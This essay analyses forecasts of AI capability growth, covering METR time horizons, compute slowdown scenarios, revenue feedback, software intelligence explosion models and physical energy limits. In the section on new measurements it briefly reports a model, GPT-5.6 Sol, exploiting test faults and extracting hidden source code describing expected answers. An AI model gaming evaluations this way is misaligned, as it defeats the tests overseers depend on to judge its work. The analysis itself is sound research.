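The published delays suggest that s is close to three. Going from a one-week to a one-month time horizon takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay grows by two years over that step, so the step would take about 38 months, nearly three times as long. With s at that value, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year after the slowdown, barely faster than chips improve.

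Concave returns would lengthen the delays. If γ falls as compute grows, each further doubling of the horizon takes more effective compute than the last, and the developer has to obtain more of it after 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. But an extra parameter can always improve a fit, and these are the same 30 data points. The longer delay mostly shows that the forecast is sensitive to curvature for which the data provide little evidence.

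### Adding researchers

Whitfill and colleagues also calculated what happens if labour contributes to research. They weighted labour at about two thirds and compute at one third, and assumed that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without labour. The difference is small because compute has grown much faster than staff and because training compute raises the horizon directly.

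This result assumes that research labour consists only of people. If AI agents do research, the labour supply could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year. Suppose the weights stay the same and compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If compute growth then halves just as growth in research labour rises to fivefold a year, the horizon would still grow at 97% of its old rate.

That is probably too optimistic, because agents run on the same scarce chips and the calculation assumes that labour can easily replace experiments. But there is some evidence that AI labour contributes a lot. METR investigated Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in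 2027*, reports that they saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration fits the rule that horizons follow compute, and slower compute growth would reverse the acceleration. If AI labour instead caused most of it, the rule was already failing in 2026.

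### A year of new measurements

METR's measurements became less certain just when they were needed for the forecast. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. A post on the results, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and its horizon was estimated at 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to estimate an upper limit.

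By May, METR was warning on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) also found that the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators treated its attempts to cheat by exploiting faults in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

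On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of tasks, some of them far longer than earlier ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by *The Information*, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

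Growth has been much faster than the forecast assumed. If GPT-5's three hours in August 2025 had doubled every seven months, the figure would have reached about 11 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Astra's figure was a working week, or 40 hours. The GPT-5 and Astra figures come from different sets of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold gap.

Compute growth does not explain the horizon's faster growth either. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, while OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. In logarithmic terms, the horizon is now growing about 1.7 times as fast as compute, whereas the forecast relies on a ratio close to 1. Reinforcement learning, better methods and AI labour could each have raised the ratio. If it stayed at about 1.7 and compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, the horizon would double every 15 months, compared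 with about two years under the old ratio.

The spending projection is also out of date. OpenAI plans to triple its spending on compute in 2026, which, with better chips, would increase its compute roughly fourfold, faster than the historical rate in the forecast. If higher spending postponed the slowdown by a year and growth then became three times slower, every later milestone would arrive two years sooner.

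The dates in the table come from applying the delay formula to the new figures and are not a forecast. The calculation starts from 40 hours at 50% reliability in September 2026 and 4 hours at 80% in early 2026, and counts 167 working hours in a month and 2,000 in a year.

| Milestone | Horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months | Growth three times slower from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% | spring 2027 | spring 2027 | none |
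| One-month tasks, 80% | late 2027 | late 2027 | none |
| One-year tasks, 50% | spring 2028 | early 2029 | 9 months |
| One-year tasks, 80% | end of 2028 | late 2030 | almost 2 years |

If the new trend is even roughly right, AI will complete one-month tasks before compute slows, and the published delays of four and seven years no longer apply to those tasks. The slowdown would instead delay longer tasks, because the reason distant milestones are delayed more than near ones does not depend on the old dates.

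### Benchmark tasks and real work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks give a misleading picture of practical work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

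On real work, agents are still far enough from one-month tasks for a compute slowdown to matter. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes a little over nine doublings. At METR's pace, agents would reach one-month tasks in mid-2029, or in late 2032 if growth became three times slower in 2028. Naam thinks real progress is slower than METR's pace, which would make the delay longer.

OpenAI's figures for less reliable work are more encouraging. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents were therefore more reliable on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Progress at 80% reliability can still be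 slow if agents learn to attempt hard tasks before they stop making mistakes on easy ones.

### Ord's forecast of slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow even if compute keeps growing. Answering readers' questions in 2026, he predicted a slowdown that year, though perhaps a small one, and "appreciable slowing" from 2027. His main reason is that the compute used for reinforcement learning has been growing from a very small base. He thought developers could increase it about tenfold before it matched the compute for pretraining, and roughly tenfold again after that, because they had already paid for a pretraining run that large with GPT-4.5. After that, it can grow only as fast as a developer's total compute.

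If compute had been growing tenfold a year, slowing to fourfold or fivefold growth would cut its yearly contribution by 30% to 40%, assuming logarithmic returns. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute. METR's November results showed no such slowdown, so that forecast can now come true only in 2027. Ord's main prediction has not yet been tested.

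He also foresaw that time horizons might keep rising anyway, because METR's measure takes little account of cost. A developer can lengthen the horizon by letting a model use more compute on each task, and the chart does not show the added cost. OpenAI's researchers are using more compute. At list prices, the median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% in a month, though part of the increase may come from giving agents more tasks rather than spending more on each one.

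His other reason for distrusting benchmarks is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers first improve skills that can be checked this way. Results on METR's newest tasks support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for it useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But ease of checking can't fully explain which tasks models do well. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, even though developers can test such code.

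Ord expects scaling to matter perhaps half as much as it has so far, though he does not claim that progress will be half as fast by any particular date. He accepts that researchers may find something new to scale, as they did with reinforcement learning when returns to pretraining seemed to be fading.

### Progress after compute slows

Others expect the slowdown to become visible later than Whitfill and colleagues do. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* thought a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032. He also guessed that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because companies that were no longer constantly expanding would learn to use what they had more effectively.

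Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay. They note that at present growth rates, methods adjust to a change in compute with a half-life of months, and that the half-life would be only slightly longer in a slowdown. Their own equations suggest that the adjustment could take considerably longer. If compute has grown by a factor of b a year and then stops growing, the rate at which methods improve halves after

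*1 / (λ · ln b)*

years. For compute that tripled every year, this is 11 months if λ is 1. The reader's two to three years correspond to a λ between 0.3 and 0.45, which would mean that extra experiments duplicate each other's results to a large extent. If compute growth falls from threefold to 1.4-fold a year instead of stopping, the improvement of methods takes 1.7 years to slow by half with λ at 1, and 3.5 years with λ at 0.5. The adjustment is fast only while compute grows fast.

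A lag greatly affects forecasts of delay because it moves the date t₀ in the formula. With a two-year lag, a compute slowdown in 2028 would begin to affect horizons in 2030, and none of the milestones in the table would slip. In practice the lag would be only partial. Methods would keep improving for a while, but training runs would stop growing at the old rate almost immediately, and the direct gain from larger runs would shrink as soon as developers released the resulting models. Growth in horizons would probably start to slow within a year, then slow further over the next two or three.

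### Observations that would separate the forecasts

Compute should still be growing quickly in 2027, so a marked slowdown in capability that year would favour Ord's view. The other views differ mainly on what happens once compute growth falls.

| View | 2027, while compute grows fast | First two years after compute slows | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons follow compute (Whitfill and colleagues) | no slowdown | growth falls in proportion to compute | stays at the lower rate |
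| Reinforcement learning runs out of room (Ord) | slower, especially at fixed cost | slower still | slow unless developers find a new way to scale |
| Progress trails compute by two to three years | no slowdown | little visible change | growth falls |
| AI labour makes up for scarce compute | steady or faster | steady or faster | depends on how far labour can replace experiments |

Time horizons measured without regard to cost can't properly test Ord's view. A better test would give each new model the same budget per task and include work that can't be checked automatically. Ord would be wrong if horizons kept doubling every few months under those conditions throughout 2027. But if horizons rose only with more spending per task, his view would hold even if METR's chart showed no slowdown.

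Outsiders would need to know how much compute each developer uses for experiments, and when that amount stopped growing quickly, to distinguish a lag from AI labour successfully substituting for compute. Both views predict steady progress at first and differ only after two or three years. Comparing developers could give an earlier answer. If one company's research compute stalled while its rivals' kept growing, and its models still kept pace for several years, experiments would be less of a bottleneck than Whitfill and colleagues assume. But the company could also keep pace by copying its rivals' published methods or training on their models' output, so the comparison would need to focus on capabilities it reached first.

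Measurement error would delay detection of a slowdown. Suppose horizons grow tenfold a year and then slow to half that rate on the logarithmic scale, or about 3.2-fold a year. After one year, the best model would have about a third of the horizon that the old trend predicted. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times METR's central estimate, and with an interval that wide, the result would still be consistent with the old trend. A single model would fall clearly below the trend only after about a year and a half, or in mid-2029 if the slowdown began at the start of 2028.

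## Whether AI can raise its own spending ceiling

The forecasts described so far assume a predetermined path for spending. They would overstate the slowdown if AI earned enough, or enlarged the world economy enough, to pay for more compute than anyone now plans to buy. AI might also keep improving without more chips by taking over the research that makes methods more efficient.

### When compute pays for more compute

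A simple model shows what the first possibility requires. It is an illustrative derivation, not a published forecast. Suppose developers spend a fixed share of AI's yearly economic value on new chips, and the chips neither improve nor wear out. Suppose also that this value is proportional to C^θ, where C is installed compute and θ is the percentage by which value rises when compute rises by 1%. Then

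*dC/dt = k · C^θ*

If C starts at 1, k is the initial growth rate. For any θ other than 1, the solution is

*C = (1 + (1 − θ) · k · t)^(1/(1 − θ))*

If θ is 0, extra compute earns no more money and C grows linearly. If θ is between 0 and 1, C grows as a power of time, and if θ is exactly 1, C grows exponentially. Above 1, C would become infinite at time 1/((θ − 1)k), so some assumption must fail before then, for instance because nobody can build chip factories that fast. The table starts from the same growth rate as the earlier paths, at which compute triples in a year.

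| θ | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 14 | 42 | 144 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 41 | 330 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 3 | 243 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | infinite after 4.6 years | – | – |

For θ below 1, each tenfold increase takes 10^(1−θ) times as long as the one before. This factor is 10 without feedback (θ = 0), 3.2 at θ = 0.5 and 1.6 at θ = 0.8.

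If chip price-performance rises at a continuous rate q, compute growth settles at q/(1 − θ). With chips that improve 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year with no feedback and about 2-fold with θ at 0.5. With θ at 0.72, it would grow 3.3-fold a year, so AI could pay for continued fast growth even if its value rose more slowly than compute.

Logarithmic returns in capability are compatible with every row of the table because, as in Altman's argument for spending, each point gained can multiply AI's economic value. If a tenfold increase in compute adds *a* points and each point multiplies value by m, then

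*θ = a · log₁₀ m*

When each tenfold increase adds 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, θ is 1 if each point raises AI's value by 12%, and 0.5 if each point raises it by 6%. Scaling laws don't determine m, which depends on what customers will pay for.

### What revenue can show

AI companies' revenue has generally grown more slowly than compute, contrary to a claim sometimes used to argue that θ must be above 1. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), their revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic as a notable exception, while the world's stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of revenue growth by the logarithm of chip growth gives a θ of 0.9. The result is 0.8 using the fourfold growth of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and 0.7 using fivefold growth in training compute. Taken literally,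 most of these values are high enough to keep compute growing at its recent pace.

These estimates are probably too high, because revenue also grew for other reasons, including better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew about tenfold a year, and the exponent that links it to revenue is only about 0.5. With that exponent, better chips and feedback would together sustain growth in computing power of about 1.9-fold a year. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, each chip would bring in more revenue, which could pay for fivefold annual growth. Much of the apparent return to compute therefore depends on progress in algorithms, which may slow when compute does.

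Adoption also makes the estimate less reliable. Many customers are still learning to use existing models, and their spending would rise for a while even if capability stopped improving. Developers also buy chips to serve new customers, so some of the causation runs from revenue to compute. Data from a single company also reflect changes in market share. If a developer doubles its compute and takes customers from its rivals, its own θ is high even though the industry's total revenue hasn't grown.

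Revenue can also understate AI's value. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments suggesting that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than the companies earn from them. Developers can't spend that surplus on chips unless they find a way to charge for it. So far they have paid for compute mostly with investors' money, so their past growth reflects investors' expectations of AI's earnings more than its actual earnings.

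### A larger share of output or a larger economy

AI revenue that tripled every year would go from 0.1% of world output to all of it in a little over six years. Until AI revenue becomes large, it can grow because customers shift spending from other things. After that, it can grow only if customers keep cutting more of their other spending, or if the economy grows with it.

Economic growth alone does not raise the ceiling much. Suppose AI supplies 5% of world output, θ is 0.8, and AI's output adds to everyone else's instead of replacing it. A tenfold increase in compute would then raise AI's contribution 6.3-fold and world output by 27%. If spending on compute could not exceed a fixed share of output, its ceiling would also rise by 27%. At the recent growth rate of 70% a year, spending would grow that much in about five months.

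Economists call growth of more than 30% a year explosive, and no country has sustained anything close to that. Even 30% growth would increase purchases of compute only about 1.8-fold a year if the share of output spent on compute stayed fixed and chips improved 1.4-fold a year. For compute to keep growing threefold a year, AI would also have to lead people to spend an ever larger share of output on it.

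Economic statistics show little sign of either effect. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) includes a far more detailed version of this feedback. Investment buys chips and pays for research on chips and algorithms. The resulting effective compute determines which tasks AI can perform, AI workers add to output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. But spending in GATE can come before revenue, because an imaginary planner who foresees the whole path chooses investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

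This planner spends enormous sums before AI has earned much. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, mentions investment above 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, about 25 times what the world is spending in 2026.

The sum is based on the value of the work AI could replace. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so an investment that brought full automation forward by six months could be worth $25 trillion. GATE assumes that AI can eventually perform every task, given enough compute and research, and that it needs no robots or other equipment to replace a human worker. Under these assumptions, economic growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks.

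Epoch AI itself does not believe the figure. Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default growth rate for 2027, 23%, extremely unlikely, and Edelman and Ho call the investment result dubious in their Epoch AI essay on lead times. Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors spend so much less. Allowing for benefits that investors can't capture barely changed the 2025 investment figure. Adding uncertainty about how many tasks AI will ever automate reduced it from 24% to about 15% of output, still far above real spending. Possible reasons for the remaining gap include regulation, future taxes and the cost of automating physical work, but they can't say which matters most. GATE also leaves out most of the delays in building data centres and chip factories.

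The GATE paper nevertheless takes the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The result is better evidence that certainty about full automation would break a spending ceiling. Someone certain that enough compute would automate all work would have no reason to stop spending at 5% or 10% of output. Investors are not certain, and GATE can't make them certain because it assumes full automation.

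### What current investment implies

One can also work backwards from what companies spend to what they must expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that has not been peer reviewed, does this for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

These companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment that wears out at 25% a year, they owned equipment worth $620 billion. The researchers expect them to invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, more than half of it to replace worn-out equipment. The rest would raise the stock of equipment to 2.7 times its original size. In the researchers' model, the most profitable stock is proportional to productivity, so the companies must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen 2.7-fold. If it has risen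 less, they are losing money on the investment.

The researchers assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose these odds to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate them.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed chance | Extra US GDP | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
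| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The last column is the most relevant to the ceiling. The five companies' forecast spending for 2026 is $755 billion, so without another jump their spending would later fall by more than 40%. Even a productivity gain large enough to justify today's boom would not justify continuing it, because once the companies own enough equipment, they need only replace what wears out. With two more jumps, spending would settle at about four times the 2026 level, which the companies would pass in 2029 if their spending grew 70% a year.

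Compute does not cause the jumps in this model. When productivity is constant, the AI sector's output is proportional to the cube root of its capital, so θ is one third. This value is a common assumption in economics rather than a measurement from AI, and it is far below the values that revenue growth suggests.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the calculation shows what managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Telecoms companies in the late 1990s laid fibre-optic cable they didn't need. When the winner takes most of the market, each company may also invest as if it will win, so that together they build too much. Applied to one company at a time, the method gives productivity gains from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, and the companies can't all be right about the same market. The estimate is also circular as evidence about a ceiling, because it infers AI's value from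 the spending that this value would have to support.

### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

The other route needs no additional chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes hypothetical AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does. The chips available at that point could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If better methods let the same chips run ever more of them, progress could keep accelerating. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

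The idea-production law gives the condition. If automated researchers do all the work, research input is proportional to the quality of methods, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises over time if

*r = λ / β > 1*

Each doubling of total research effort must produce more than one doubling of efficiency. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and progress slows.

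Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between training efficiency, which doubles every eight months, and the price of running a model, which halves about every four months but also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, compares Forethought's estimate with several others.

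| Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields, Forethought | – | 1 to 4 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Image recognition, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.3 | 0.4 to 3.6 and 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Cost of running a model for a fixed task, Tadepalli | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

Most central estimates are slightly above 1, and most ranges extend below it.

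### The compute that experiments need

Researchers also need chips for experiments, and this could stop the acceleration even if r is above 1. Suppose labour contributes a share w of research input and experiments contribute the rest. With a fixed number of chips, better methods increase the number of automated researchers but not the number of experiments, so acceleration requires w · r > 1. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gave labour a weight of about two thirds, which means r would have to exceed about 1.5. Only the language model estimate is above that among the central estimates in the table. If labour can't replace experiments at all, no value of r is high enough to sustain the acceleration.

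Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. If an experiment that needs 1,000 chips today needs 500 next year, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the condition is again r > 1. This argument is convincing for experiments that test an idea at a fixed level of capability. It is weaker for ideas that researchers have to test on models as large as the newest ones, because those models take as much compute as the developer can spare. Forethought also worries that training each new generation could take months, and it again answers that better algorithms would make training runs progressively shorter.

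Cunningham and colleagues point out that new methods may help only on larger systems, as the comparison of Transformers with older designs suggests. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that a fixed stock of chips can't exploit. In the extreme case they describe, capability stops rising once new methods need more training compute than is available, however good the methods become.

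### Efficiency and the tasks left to people

AI does not yet do everything a researcher does, so Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks it automates rises gradually, instead of assuming full automation. He derives two conditions that must both hold for an explosion.

One condition is that AI becomes cheaper to run fast enough. If AI learned new tasks but never became more efficient, developers would spread the same chips over more kinds of work without gaining any labour. The other condition is that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough. With his central estimate of how well one research task can substitute for another, automating half of all tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold.

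He estimates the second rate from METR's time horizons. In METR's task collection, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that remained for people. The resulting ratio is 3.5, well above the 1 required to meet the condition. The ratio for the efficiency condition is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold.

The uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

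His model leaves out experiments, so staff is its only measure of research effort. If compute for experiments, growing 3.3-fold a year, made up half of that effort, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. The result is too close to the threshold to show whether fixed chips would be enough.

### Measuring the feedback today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the software feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much methods improve with research effort, how much the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when methods improve, and how much research effort rises with each index point. They set the first at 1, assuming that methods and research effort have both tripled each year, and the second at 6.5, equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold gain in efficiency. With these values, progress is self-sustaining if each index point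 makes research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, whereas meeting the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

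The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the staff's own estimate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, which is reasonable but depends on their central numbers. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

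The developers have published other measurements of AI's contribution to their research.

| Developer | What it measured | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Counts lines, not their usefulness |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's research decisions beat its staff's | 64% in April 2026, 50% for 2025 models | Tests decisions, not finished research |
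| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs internal coding agents | Grew 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | Measures use, from a start below 1% |

The third row is closest to the input Tadepalli's model requires. Anthropic divided its research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. But it published only the totals, so outsiders can't see which work remains to be automated. Even if AI fully automated the 26% of tasks it "leads", unlimited AI labour on them would raise research output only about 2.2-fold at Tadepalli's central values. This suggests that a fourfold gain across all research is too high, unless AI also helps people a lot with the tasks they still lead.

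None of these measurements shows how much faster methods improved as a result. AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve.

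### How the two routes combine

In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, the strengths of the two feedbacks add up, so progress can accelerate even if neither is strong enough alone. The total has to exceed 1. The software feedback has a strength of about 0.56 if the fourfold productivity gain is right, or 0.28 if the true gain is twofold. The feedback through spending on training compute has a strength equal to θ, so the total would reach 1 with a θ of about 0.44 in the first case or 0.72 in the second. A lower θ would be enough if more revenue also paid for more research compute. Such values are plausible for a single company, given the revenue figures. For the world economy, where AI still contributes a small share of output, θ is probably only a few hundredths.

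The two kinds of feedback also work at different speeds, because software can spread through a company in days, while new data centres and chip factories take years to build. If automated research accelerated soon, most of the early progress would have to be made on chips that developers already own or have ordered.

Faster research would not necessarily bring in the money for more chips, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as writing faster code for training, from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but remain much less useful in work that is harder to check.

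## Physical limits compared with economic ceilings

Even a developer with unlimited money could not run unlimited compute, because every operation uses energy and gives off heat. Money will run short many decades before the energy available on Earth does. But present chip technology could run out of efficiency gains only about a decade after spending reaches its ceiling, which is sooner than people who write about AI growth often assume physical limits will matter.

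### The energy cost of an operation

Almost all processors today use a technology called CMOS, in which tiny switches called transistors hold each bit as an electric charge. Changing a bit charges or discharges a transistor and the wire attached to it, and nearly all the energy stored there turns into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the least energy that such a chip could use. In simplified form, their model is

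*energy per operation = N · (Q + c · l · V²)*

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q the heat from one switch, c the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it holds per volt), l the length of wire for each switch and V the voltage. For a multiplication of 4-bit numbers they put N between 30 and 3,000. The low figure comes from a bare circuit of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch each time, and the high figure allows for the control circuits that real chips need.

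Wires limit energy efficiency more than transistors do. With perfect wires, the middle of the range would be about 2×10¹⁶ operations per joule, compared with about 4×10¹⁵ with perfect transistors. Smaller transistors need shorter wires, but the capacitance per metre of wire did not fall in industry data from 2007 to 2022.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the whole chip is 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining gain could easily be as small as 40-fold or as large as 1,000-fold.

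Nvidia lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips at 1.6×10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6×10¹² operations per joule. The limit is still about 180 times higher. That gap is barely smaller than the H100's, mainly because the H100 figure covers only the chip, while the Rubin figure appears to cover the whole site.

### Landauer's bound and the Earth's energy

A much lower minimum applies to any machine that erases information. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least

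*k · T · ln 2*

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules, and experiments have confirmed it, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026). Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. A perfect machine could then do 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule, about four million times as many as the Rubin site.

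*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". CMOS chips can't get close to them because holding a bit reliably takes a transistor 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and each operation involves many transistors and wires. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go below Landauer's bound, but Ho and colleagues leave it out because it would require a substantial redesign of chips.

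The total energy supply is the other physical limit. *GATE* assumes that computing could use at most 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off as heat, or 5×10²² joules a year. That is 100 times humanity's present energy use. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so they could grow about 50,000-fold before reaching this limit.

| Limit | Distance from today, in orders of magnitude | Main uncertainty |
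|---|---|---|
| CMOS efficiency | 2.3 | 0.7 either way |
| Landauer's bound | 6.6 | Bits erased per operation |
| 1% of the Earth's energy | 4.7 | 2 either way |
| CMOS efficiency and the Earth's energy together | 7.0 | 3.6 to 10.4 |
| Landauer's bound and the Earth's energy together | 11.3 | Both of the above |

The range in the fourth row comes from GATE. At the low end, chips fall well short of the central efficiency estimate and AI uses only as much energy as humanity does now. At the high end, AI uses all the energy the Earth gives off. Forethought's distances for the first three rows are similar, at about 2, 6 and 5 orders of magnitude.

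### From distance to years

If compute grows by a factor of b each year, it takes n / log₁₀ b years to grow by n orders of magnitude. The table applies this to four growth paths. The first rate is close to the growth rate of compute in recent training runs, the second is the growth rate of new chip sales, and the third is the rate if spending stays flat while chips keep improving. The linear path starts from a stock that had been tripling every year.

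| Distance | 4.5 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 1.4 times a year | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 orders of magnitude | 5.5 years | 9 years | 25 years | 3,600 years |
| 7 | 11 years | 18 years | 48 years | 9 million years |
| 10 | 15 years | 25 years | 68 years | 9 billion years |
| 11.3 | 17 years | 28 years | 77 years | 180 billion years |

Moving a limit by one order of magnitude changes the date when growth reaches it by a year and a half on the fastest path, 4.5-fold a year, and by seven years on the 1.4-fold path. Slowing growth from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold delays reaching a limit ten orders of magnitude away by 53 years. Economics sets the growth rate, so it usually affects the date more than the limit's exact position does. The position still matters on the 1.4-fold path, where GATE's full range runs from 25 to 71 years.

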